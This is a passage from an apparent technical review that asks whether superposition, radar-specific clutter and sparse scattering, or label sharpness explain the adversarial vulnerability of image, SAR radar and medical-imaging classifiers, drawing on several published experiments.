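Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's 2-norm. Vulnerability, measured by the damage to the network's reconstruction, more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated as the sum of the squared weights in W, divided by m. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so it adds about 1 to the sum. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

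Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment using 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which the share of features present ranged from 100% to 10%. Sparser data produced more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack.

Making the data sparser changes the inputs as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis expect this to work against their result, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer open paths through the ReLUs. They trained a second set of networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In one pair they examined closely, average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

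Two of their results show that the number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine vulnerability. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters too. Pairing may reduce vulnerability because each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU discards the interference.

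### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet18

Researchers can set the features of a toy network, but they don't know in advance which features a network trained on photographs will have. Gorton and Lewis therefore measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild a layer's activations from only a few of them at a time. The more features a layer packs together, the harder its activations should be to rebuild.

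Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with versions trained adversarially at three strengths. Autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign that the robust networks have less superposition, and could think of no other way for robustness to lower the reconstruction error.

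Reconstruction error is only a rough proxy for superposition. If a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, an autoencoder could rebuild them well from a few dictionary entries, however much the features overlap. Adversarial training could concentrate the activations in this way by removing faint patterns from the network.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active entries rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, as expected if an attack works by raising many features slightly, but only to 128 under FGSM. FGSM often fools ordinary ImageNet networks, so an attack can probably succeed without a large rise in active features.

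Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and got a mixed result. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and combined the shares into an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 100 when 100 features have equal shares, and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly everything. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with one taken directly from the weights.

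Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase or reduce superposition, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Networks that distinguished only two classes of handwritten digits or clothing gained features, up to twice the original number. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by as much as 60%, though wide enough networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

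The two studies may not conflict, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues would expect a network of limited size to drop features on such a demanding task. But their results show that a network can become more robust while storing more features in the same layer. The superposition account could still be right if the new features overlapped in less harmful ways, but F does not measure how harmful the overlap is.

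### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests more specifically whether the overlaps predict the perturbation that an attack will find. In the task built for this test, each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The researchers can recompute the true label after any change, so they don't have to keep changes small and assume that a person would still give the same label.

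Their network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ and then scores each class c by projecting onto a direction w_c. To move an input from class s to class t, the best perturbation of a given 2-norm is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained network, evidence for a class enters along nearly the same direction that the network uses to score it. An attack from class s to class t therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), including classes unrelated to s or t. For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and let the attack go from class 1 to class 2. If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the product is zero and the attack doesn't change its evidence. If the direction is (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41 and the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it raises the evidence for class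 2. In both cases, the network stores three classes in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension can't explain the difference.

The perturbations PGD found closely matched those the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

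This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. PGD follows gradients, so it should find nearly the same direction whether or not the classes overlap. The Square Attack's result is more informative because that attack uses no gradients. Its similarity to the formula was 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, which is lower than PGD's but well above chance.

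Changing the amount of superposition gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change to the input that altered the network's answer also altered the true label. The next table shows robust accuracy when Stevinson and colleagues added classes without adding dimensions.

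| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension (%) | 2 classes per dimension (%) | 3 classes per dimension (%) | 4 classes per dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes alone doesn't explain the fall in robust accuracy. A network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% robust accuracy, while one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept only 11.1%. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

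The toy networks also suggest why perturbations transfer. Rotating all the directions in a network together doesn't change their overlaps, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attack even if their weights differ. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated in the training data. Without correlations, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

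### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. With ten classes, a two-dimensional layer forces heavy overlap, while a ten-dimensional layer has room for every class. For each successful attack, they compared the effect that the overlaps predict for each class with how much the pixel changes actually push towards that class. They left out the original and new labels, which would match automatically. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with an infinity-norm budget of 2/255.

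| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The overlaps predict an attack's side effects well when the layer is narrow, probably partly because of geometry. An attack on a two-dimensional layer can only move the activations within a plane, and to succeed it must move them roughly from one class towards the other, so its effects on other classes can't differ much from the prediction. The correlations also fell as the layer widened on three other photograph datasets, and with ResNet-50 and a third architecture. Networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar overlaps, such as cats being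 close to dogs.

The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by four fifths, almost to 0.11, the value for ten directions spaced as far apart as possible, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly afterward at width 2 and 15% at width 10. In the toy task, by contrast, giving each class its own dimension removed adversarial examples completely.

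Stevinson and colleagues instead argue from these figures that adversarial vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with clean accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. That may be right, but the figures also show that a network can be fragile without overlap between classes in its final layer. Features in earlier layers, which the narrow layer doesn't affect, may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and that other causes may dominate in networks with plenty of capacity.

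A network may use only a few of the dimensions in a wide layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in a vision transformer whose final layer had 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training settings can therefore make features overlap in a wide layer, as they must in a narrow one.

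### A ten-class radar task

The standard MSTAR task has only ten classes, and the final layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions. The network has more than enough dimensions to represent each class separately, yet radar classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. This seems to rule out superposition as a shared cause in radar and optical classifiers.

However, the argument depends on a network with ten outputs storing only about ten features. A tank's radar image changes greatly as the tank turns, so the network may need separate patterns for different viewing angles. If it learned one pattern per vehicle for every 5° of rotation, ten vehicles would require 720 patterns, more than the 512 dimensions available. Each pattern would also be absent from almost every image, which is the condition under which Elhage and colleagues found superposition. The figure of 720 is only illustrative,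 because networks probably reuse some patterns across angles and vehicles, but ten classes could still require hundreds of features.

Many radar classifiers may also have features that the radar task doesn't need. Shaya's main network started with weights learned from photographs, which already encode features for many everyday objects. Further training on ten vehicles may leave many of these features in place, where an attacker could use them. A network trained on MSTAR from random weights would not have these features, so if it were just as fragile, they could not explain the fragility.

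Other properties of MSTAR suggest that a network trained on it may store fewer features. Clutter and speckle appear in every image, so the features that describe them would almost always be active. Bereska and colleagues studied networks that sort or reverse short sequences, where the features are also active on almost every input. With fewer dimensions, these networks lost accuracy but did not go into superposition. A radar classifier that relies mainly on background texture might therefore store few features, with little overlap.

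Counting the features in a fragile SAR network and measuring their overlap would help test whether superposition is the shared cause. If the network stored few features with little overlap in any layer, superposition could not explain its fragility and so could not be the shared cause, though it might still contribute to failures on photographs. If the network stored many overlapping features, its fragility would be consistent with superposition, but other causes would remain possible.

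Bereska and colleagues' method could provide a first estimate. They warn that their figures are useful for comparing networks measured in the same way, but should not be read as literal counts. The natural comparison is between two networks with the same architecture, one trained on MSTAR and the other on an equal number of photographs in ten classes. MSTAR's small size may not be a serious obstacle, because the method treats each position in a convolutional layer as a separate sample. A layer with an 8 × 8 grid would give about 176,000 samples from the 2,747 training images, although neighbouring positions would be far from independent.

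Repeating the narrow-layer experiment on MSTAR would test the final layer separately. If accuracy under attack stayed low at every width, as it did on CIFAR-10, the radar weakness would have to come from earlier layers or from something other than superposition.

The wrong labels that attacks produce on MSTAR suggest that the final layer is not the whole explanation. Stevinson and colleagues think that similar overlaps develop in separately trained networks because the same pairs of classes are hard to tell apart. When they started from a network trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to nearly 100%, and the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between training runs. MSTAR classifiers are also nearly perfect on clean images, so the arrangement in their final layers should also differ between networks. Yet attacks on different MSTAR networks mostly cause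 the D7 bulldozer to be mislabeled as one of the same three vehicles. This agreement probably comes from the radar images or from features in earlier layers.

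## Causes specific to radar: clutter, sparse scattering and physical limits

The explanations so far would apply to any sensor, but a rival view holds that radar classifiers are fragile for reasons specific to radar. A vehicle's radar image consists of a few bright scattering points, so changing one or two may make it resemble another vehicle's. Because so little of the image describes the vehicle, a network trained on MSTAR also learns to use the surrounding clutter, which happens to differ between classes. If these two weaknesses account for most successful attacks on radar classifiers, it is a coincidence that photograph classifiers are fragile too.

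### One patch of ground per vehicle

Researchers knew about the clutter problem long before they attacked radar networks. Shaya traces this finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warns against comparing methods that crop the images to different sizes, partly because the amount of background can affect accuracy.

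The clutter differs between classes because of how the data were collected. According to *SAIPAS*, all the MSTAR images it used of a given class, in both the training and test sets, show the same patch of ground from different angles. The sites were all flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect its radar echoes. Each patch therefore has its own brightness and texture, which a network can learn to associate with the vehicle parked there. Shaya notes that the collection details that might fully explain the differences are not public.

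ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, has the same problem. Shaya's network identified the vehicle type in 63.3% of test images with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Shaya then trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% on the vehicle alone, so the unfamiliar background was causing errors.

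### What share of the score comes from clutter

Li, Yang and colleagues measured how much a network relies on clutter using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. They divided each MSTAR image into target, shadow and clutter, and replaced different combinations of these regions with noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions keep their original pixels. With C for clutter, T for target and H for shadow, the clutter's value is

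φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C, T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C, H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C, T, H) − v(T, H)].

This is the average amount that restoring the clutter adds to the score across the six orders in which the three regions can be restored. The clutter's share is this average divided by the sum of the absolute values of the three regions' averages.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter (%) | Target (%) | Shadow (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
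|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.30 | 35.91 | 44.52 | 19.57 | 95.70 |
| AM-CNN | 2.60 | 27.08 | 53.23 | 19.69 | 97.17 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.02 | 31.03 | 40.79 | 28.18 | 92.83 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.53 | 33.29 | 38.16 | 28.55 | 93.06 |
| MVGGNet | 16.81 | 34.21 | 33.02 | 32.77 | 95.83 |
| ResNet34 | 21.29 | 39.39 | 34.53 | 26.08 | 95.81 |
| ResNet50 | 23.53 | 37.80 | 36.46 | 25.74 | 98.00 |
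| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.83 | 49.69 | 27.35 | 22.96 | 98.19 |

In the four largest networks, clutter contributed more to the score than the vehicle did. A network's clutter share can't be inferred from its test accuracy, since AM-CNN has the lowest share and ConvNeXt-Tiny the highest, yet they are about equally accurate. For the four vehicles that stand out least from their surroundings, the target pixels even lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct class. In the training run that Li, Yang and colleagues plotted, A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early, which loosely fits Li and Li's theory that weak patterns spread over many patches can dominate early in training.

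The exact shares depend on the method, because filling a region with noise produces images unlike any the network has seen. Peng, Xie and colleagues (*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, 2023) also calculated Shapley values on MSTAR, using a normalised confidence score. They found a similar clutter share for AM-CNN (27.8%) but a much lower one for A-ConvNet (24.0%).

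### Brightness and texture

Clutter could reveal the class through its brightness or its texture. To separate the two, Li, Yang and colleagues used the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average pixel value of the target with that of the clutter:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(target average / clutter average).

In MSTAR, this ratio differs between classes but is similar in each class's training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues removed the link by drawing a new ratio at random for each image, for example between 11 and 14 dB, and multiplying the clutter by

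10^((old SCR − new SCR)/20).

If an image starts at 8 dB and the new ratio is 12 dB, this factor is 0.63, so the clutter becomes darker. Its texture stays the same because every clutter pixel is multiplied by the same factor. Randomising the ratio reduced the clutter's share of the score, which confirms that networks had been using the clutter's brightness. Networks with many parameters still relied heavily on clutter, which Li, Yang and colleagues attribute to its texture.

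Peng, Xie and colleagues kept each vehicle and its shadow but replaced the surroundings with real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection, recorded by the same sensor. The accuracy of six networks fell by 47.6 to 72.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 35 to 73 points even when they kept the original clutter but brightened it by 3 dB, and by 24 to 63 points when they dimmed it by 3 dB. If the clutter averages 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, these are average changes of about 16 and 11 grey levels out of 255. Both changes are larger than most attacks are allowed to make, but neither required a search for a damaging pattern.

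Networks can learn to ignore most of the clutter. Peng, Xie and colleagues retrained their networks on pairs of images that showed the same vehicle, one with its original clutter and one with blank or artificial clutter, and penalised differences between the internal features the network produced for each. The clutter's share fell from between 24% and 44% to below 9%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 1.3 points. After retraining, swapping in other real clutter lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points, although brighter clutter still lowered one network's accuracy by 21.5 points.

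### Spurious cues and non-robust features

A spurious cue predicts the label only because of how the data was collected, so it fails when the scene changes. A non-robust feature can fail even in the original scene, under a tiny change chosen to reverse it. For example, if a real difference between two tanks amounts to a few grey levels at one scattering point, it is non-robust but not spurious.

The brightness of clutter can be a spurious cue, a non-robust one or both, depending on the pixel scale. Suppose the clutter around one vehicle is 11 dB darker than the vehicle, and the clutter around another is 14 dB darker. On a linear scale where both vehicles average 100 out of 255, the clutter averages 28 around the first and 20 around the second. An attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels can make one look like the other, so the cue is both spurious and non-robust. On a logarithmic scale that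 spans 40 dB, the same 3 dB difference is 19 grey levels. The attacker can't reach the midpoint between the two clutter levels, so the cue is spurious but robust to that attack.

A cue that fails in a new scene can therefore make a classifier harder to fool in the old one. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studied this effect in a linear model and on photographs. Suppose a real feature and a spurious one both equal 1 for a class. If a classifier uses only the real feature, with a weight of 1, its score is 1, and an attacker needs a change with a 2-norm of 1 to reduce the score to zero. If the classifier gives both features a weight of 0.5, the score is still 1, but the attacker needs a change of 1/√(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.41, because the evidence is spread over two features. In a new scene where the spurious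 feature equals −1, the second classifier's score is zero before any attack.

Under an infinity-norm budget, the attacker can change both features at once, so spreading the evidence across them gives no protection. Moayeri and colleagues found that, under this budget, a spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the real ones.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared twenty adversarially trained photograph classifiers with ordinary ones on five datasets. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, especially after 2-norm training. If reliance on visible backgrounds were the main source of fragility, training against attacks should have reduced that reliance. They acknowledge that the spurious patterns other researchers blame for fragility may differ in kind from the backgrounds they studied. Their results also show that networks rely on backgrounds in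 photographs, as they do in radar images, although the link between ground and vehicle in MSTAR is unusually tight.

### When clutter makes a network look robust

In the paper that introduced the SRAW warping attack, Zhang and colleagues call it "negative robustness" when a network seems to resist attacks only because it relies on the background instead of the vehicle. MSTAR's test images keep each vehicle on its original ground, so an attack that mainly disturbs the vehicle would leave the background clutter intact, and the network could still give the right answer. The same network might fail on an unaltered image of the vehicle in another field.

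The direct evidence for this is weak. Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, and found that the highlights fell more on the background than on the vehicle. This doesn't show that relying on the background made the networks harder to fool. They also split MSTAR at random into training and test images, so views of a vehicle from almost the same angle could appear in both, which may have encouraged the networks to rely on the background. Shaya avoids random splits because such images are nearly identical.

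Moayeri and colleagues' theory offers a mechanism by which clutter could add robustness. Because the attacks on MSTAR used an infinity-norm budget, clutter should do so only if the clutter cue is large compared with the differences between vehicles. This seems unlikely on a linear scale, where grass is dark, but more plausible on a logarithmic one.

One comparison between studies does fit the claim. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest clutter share in Li, Yang and colleagues' tests, and a ConvNeXt resisted PGD best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only one architecture and the two groups trained their networks on different splits of the data.

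A better test would be to attack Peng, Xie and colleagues' networks before and after retraining. If the retrained networks were easier to fool, clutter had been making the originals more robust. If they were much harder to fool, clutter would be a major cause of radar's fragility, as the rival view predicts. Little change would suggest that the weakness lies mostly in how networks process the vehicle itself. Li, Yang and colleagues also treat overfitting to clutter and sensitivity to small changes in the target as separate weaknesses.

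### Weights borrowed from photographs

Some radar classifiers may be fragile because they were built from photograph classifiers. In early work on radar recognition, according to Wickramasinghe and colleagues, researchers took networks such as AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet that were already trained on photographs and adjusted them on radar data. If filters that respond to faint patterns in photographs survive this adjustment, the two domains share a cause, but only because researchers reused the trained networks.

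Researchers have disagreed about how useful photograph-trained weights are for radar:

- *Artificial Generation of Big Data for Improving Image Classification* (2017) trained a ResNet-50 on SAR images from random weights and from weights learned on ImageNet. The results were practically the same, and the paper suggests that even low-level patterns in photographs and radar images differ too much to transfer.
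- *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition* (2019) recommends an intermediate stage of training on other radar images.
- *Classification of Large-Scale High-Resolution SAR Images with Deep Transfer Learning* (2020) calls direct transfer from everyday photographs controversial and uses overhead photographs as a bridge.
- *Deep Learning on SAR Imagery* (2023) found that photograph-trained weights gave much better maps of sea ice in a July image, taken during the melt season.

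The benefit probably depends on the network and the amount of radar data. Li, Yang and colleagues found that photograph-trained weights were critical for ConvNeXt-Tiny, raising its test accuracy on MSTAR from 55% to 98%. The weights also reduced its overfitting to clutter, but ConvNeXt-Tiny still had the highest clutter share of the eight networks.

Training first on radar images doesn't remove the clutter problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of about 180,000 SAR images before training on vehicles. When the vehicle was removed from the image, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the photograph-trained ConvNeXt, so it was better at using the background. Shaya suggests that filling in radar images teaches a network to model the texture of terrain, but didn't test this.

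Inherited weights can't be the whole explanation, because radar networks without them are also fragile. A-ConvNet is a small network that researchers designed for radar and normally train from scratch. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy on MSTAR from 98.1% to 41.9%. To test whether inherited weights add to the problem, researchers could train one ResNet-50 from inherited weights and another from scratch until they were equally accurate, then attack both. ConvNeXt-Tiny would be a poor choice because its two versions differ so much in accuracy before any attack.

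### Changes to the scene

Most of the attacks described so far edit the pixels of a finished image. An attacker who can alter only the scene or the radar echoes has far less freedom, so a network that pixel edits can fool might still be safe in practice.

In 2022, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* replaced unrestricted pixel changes with simulated scattering points, each described by seven numbers in a standard model of radar echoes. Adding one point fooled eight MSTAR networks 53.7% of the time on average, two points 77.1% and three points 87.2%. Three points have 21 adjustable numbers, compared with 7,744 pixels in the cropped images, so the networks remain fragile even when the attacker controls very little. However, each point makes a large change to a small part of the image, whereas PGD changes every pixel faintly.

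The two kinds of attack seem to exploit different weaknesses. One added point fooled A-ConvNet on 60% of images and MobileNetV2, a network designed for photographs, on 40%. With a budget equal to the average change per pixel that one such point causes, less than one grey level, PGD fooled A-ConvNet on 2% of images and MobileNetV2 on all of them. Training against one kind of attack also gave no useful protection against the other, as A-ConvNet's accuracy shows:

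| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Trained against PGD (%) | Trained against added points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |
| One added point | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Three added points | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |

Training against PGD should make a network rely less on faint patterns, but it left A-ConvNet just as vulnerable to one added point. This result is the best support for the rival view's claim about sparse scattering. When a handful of bright points identify a vehicle, adding another can change the classification without exploiting any faint pattern. Photograph classifiers may be similarly vulnerable to stickers and other local changes, so making the same comparison on photographs would show how much of this weakness is specific to radar.

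The results give less support to the part about clutter. When the search for a damaging point started in the clutter, it succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% when it started on the vehicle or its shadow. But a single point can't change a cue spread over thousands of clutter pixels very much, so this doesn't rule out a weakness to changes across the whole background.

Later simulations modelled the physics in more detail. *SAIPAS* notes that the 2022 method could place points in the radar shadow, where a real object would return no echo. Its own simulation modelled how the echoes of reflectors change with viewing angle. Arrangements chosen to fool the network A-ConvNet succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for random ones. Bright reflectors therefore do little harm unless someone arranges them to fool the network, much as random noise in a photograph does little harm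 compared with an adversarial change.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a ship-detection network by weakening part of a ship's echo, with a limit on the energy of the change. The network's mean average precision, a measure of how reliably it finds ships, fell from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. They made the changes digitally, on 100 test images. Their attack used each ship's known position, while the comparison methods placed patches at random, so its lead over them is probably exaggerated.

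According to *SAIPAS*, nobody has yet physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system. Its simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and cases where one object blocks the radar's view of another. We therefore know that fragility persists under simplified physical limits, but not how much would remain in the field.

### Why feasible changes depend on the sensor

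Let s be the scene, u a physical change to it, and O the process that turns its echoes into a complex-valued image. The changes that an attacker can make to the amplitude image are

|O(s + u)| − |O(s)|, for every physically possible u.

The set of physically feasible changes to a radar image depends on the radar and the scene, not on the classifier's weights. The weights determine which changes would make the classifier fail. A physical attack needs a change that is both feasible and damaging. Replacing the radar with a camera would alter the set of feasible changes even if the two classifiers were equally fragile.

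The physical changes that are feasible against radar differ from those against a camera because radar echoes have phase. Two equal echoes in the same pixel double in amplitude when they are in phase and cancel when they are in opposite phase, so moving a reflector by less than a centimetre can switch them from one to the other. The 2022 simulation added amplitudes directly, which treats the echoes as always in phase. Peng and colleagues also say that designing a physical change takes detailed knowledge of the viewing geometry, the surroundings and the radar's processing. A sticker on a road sign can be designed without this knowledge, but its printed pattern would have little effect on a radar, which responds to shape and material, not visible colour.

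Success rates for physical attacks therefore can't settle whether adversarial examples in radar and optical images share a cause. *SAIPAS* does not compare its rates even with those of other radar attacks, because each study models and limits the physical changes differently. If radar classifiers proved harder to fool in the field than optical ones, that might be because attackers can make fewer useful physical changes, even though the networks are just as sensitive to changes in the pixels. A study of causes should instead give the attacker equal freedom on both sensors, even if no real attacker would have it.

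## Medical images, speech and radio signals compared

If one mechanism makes all classifiers fragile but the data determine how fragile they are, some measurable property of a dataset should predict how badly networks trained on it fail under attack. The best-studied candidate is label sharpness, which comes from medical imaging. Speech, radio signals and laser ranging offer another kind of test because their raw data are not pictures.

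### Label sharpness

A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan from healthy to cancerous, although the two scans may look almost the same. A cat and a lorry differ nearly everywhere in the picture. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, by Konz and Mazurowski, turns this contrast into a number. For a dataset with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, label sharpness is

K = max over all pairs of images of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂.

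The numerator is 0 for a pair of images with the same label and 1 for a pair with different labels, so K is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.

Suppose a dataset has four images of two pixels each. A = (0.1, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.4) have label 0, while C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (0.9, 0.6) have label 1.

| Pair | Distance | Label difference / distance |
|---|---|---|
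| A and C | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| A and D | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B and D | 0.63 | 1.58 |

The label sharpness K is 2. Adding a fifth image at (0.3, 0.5) with label 1, only 0.1 from B, would raise K to 10. A single wrong label on a near-duplicate can therefore dominate the measure.

Konz and Mazurowski link label sharpness, K, to robustness through the network's steepness, K_f, the fastest rate at which its output changes. An earlier theorem guarantees that an attacker must change the input by at least M/(√2K_f), where M is the correct class's lead. A network that fits a large enough training set has to be about as steep as the labels, so K_f approaches K. Doubling K then halves the guaranteed minimum change.

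The proof has a large gap because it assumes that K_f approaches K only for pairs of real images, and Konz and Mazurowski exclude adversarial images from that assumption. A network could be far steeper in directions in which real images hardly vary, where the manifold explanations locate the weakness. The proof may also require an enormous training set, because the typical distance between neighbouring images shrinks as N^(−1/d). With 15 intrinsic dimensions, going from 500 to 1,750 images reduces that distance by only 8%. The evidence for label sharpness therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

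### Eleven datasets and six networks

Konz and Mazurowski used seven radiology datasets: MRI scans of the brain, breast and prostate; CT scans of the brain; and X-rays of the chest, the knee, and bones and joints in general. They also used four datasets of everyday images, which were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of photographed house numbers. Every task had two classes. They trained three ResNets and three VGGs on 500 to 1,750 images per dataset, then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

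Label sharpness was typically about 0.00025 for the radiology datasets and 0.0001 for the others. Only their ratio is safe to use, because the values themselves imply that the closest images with different labels are about 4,000 and 10,000 apart, respectively. On the paper's stated pixel scale of 0 to 1, two greyscale images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart.

The values would be possible on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, changing each pixel by up to 2 grey levels moves a greyscale image by at most 448, about a ninth of the distance between the closest radiology images with different labels. A classifier with its boundary halfway between those images would easily withstand the attack. Sharp labels leave a network less room for error, but they don't make this much fragility unavoidable.

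Networks trained on radiology images usually degraded more under attack. The table shows the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss under attack at a budget of 2/255. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, and a negative correlation means that loss rose less in networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness.

| Network | All 11 datasets | 7 radiology datasets | 4 everyday datasets |
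|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.70 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.36 |

Across all budgets, the correlations for the full set of 11 ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, roughly as expected if a single cause varied in strength with the data. The architectures, training method and attack were the same for radiology and everyday images, so no separate medical mechanism is needed to explain the difference in damage.

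However, with only eleven datasets, each counted as one point, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At this budget, the correlations for three of the six networks exceed that threshold, two of them narrowly. The six results are also not independent, because all the networks were trained on the same data.

The last column shows a more serious problem. Among everyday images alone, the correlation was negative for every network at every budget. Four datasets are too few to establish a negative relation, but the result suggests that the overall positive correlation comes largely from the gap between radiology and everyday images. Any other property that separates the two groups would produce a similar correlation.

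In 2021, Ma, Niu and colleagues found medical images more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than natural images. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), they offered two reasons: medical images have complex, fine-grained features, and networks designed for photographs may be too large for medical tasks. The second reason could apply to radar too.

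The medical tasks were also harder. With 9,250 training images, each of the six networks had at least three times as much test loss on chest X-rays as on CIFAR-10 before any attack. When a network has low confidence on clean images, the correct class has only a small lead, so a weak attack can change the prediction.

Some of the sharpness comes from how researchers built the datasets. In the breast and brain MRI sets, a slice counts as healthy if it is at least five slices away from any slice with a tumour. Two similar slices from one patient can therefore have different labels. A dataset with one slice per patient might have a lower K, even if the images came from the same scanner.

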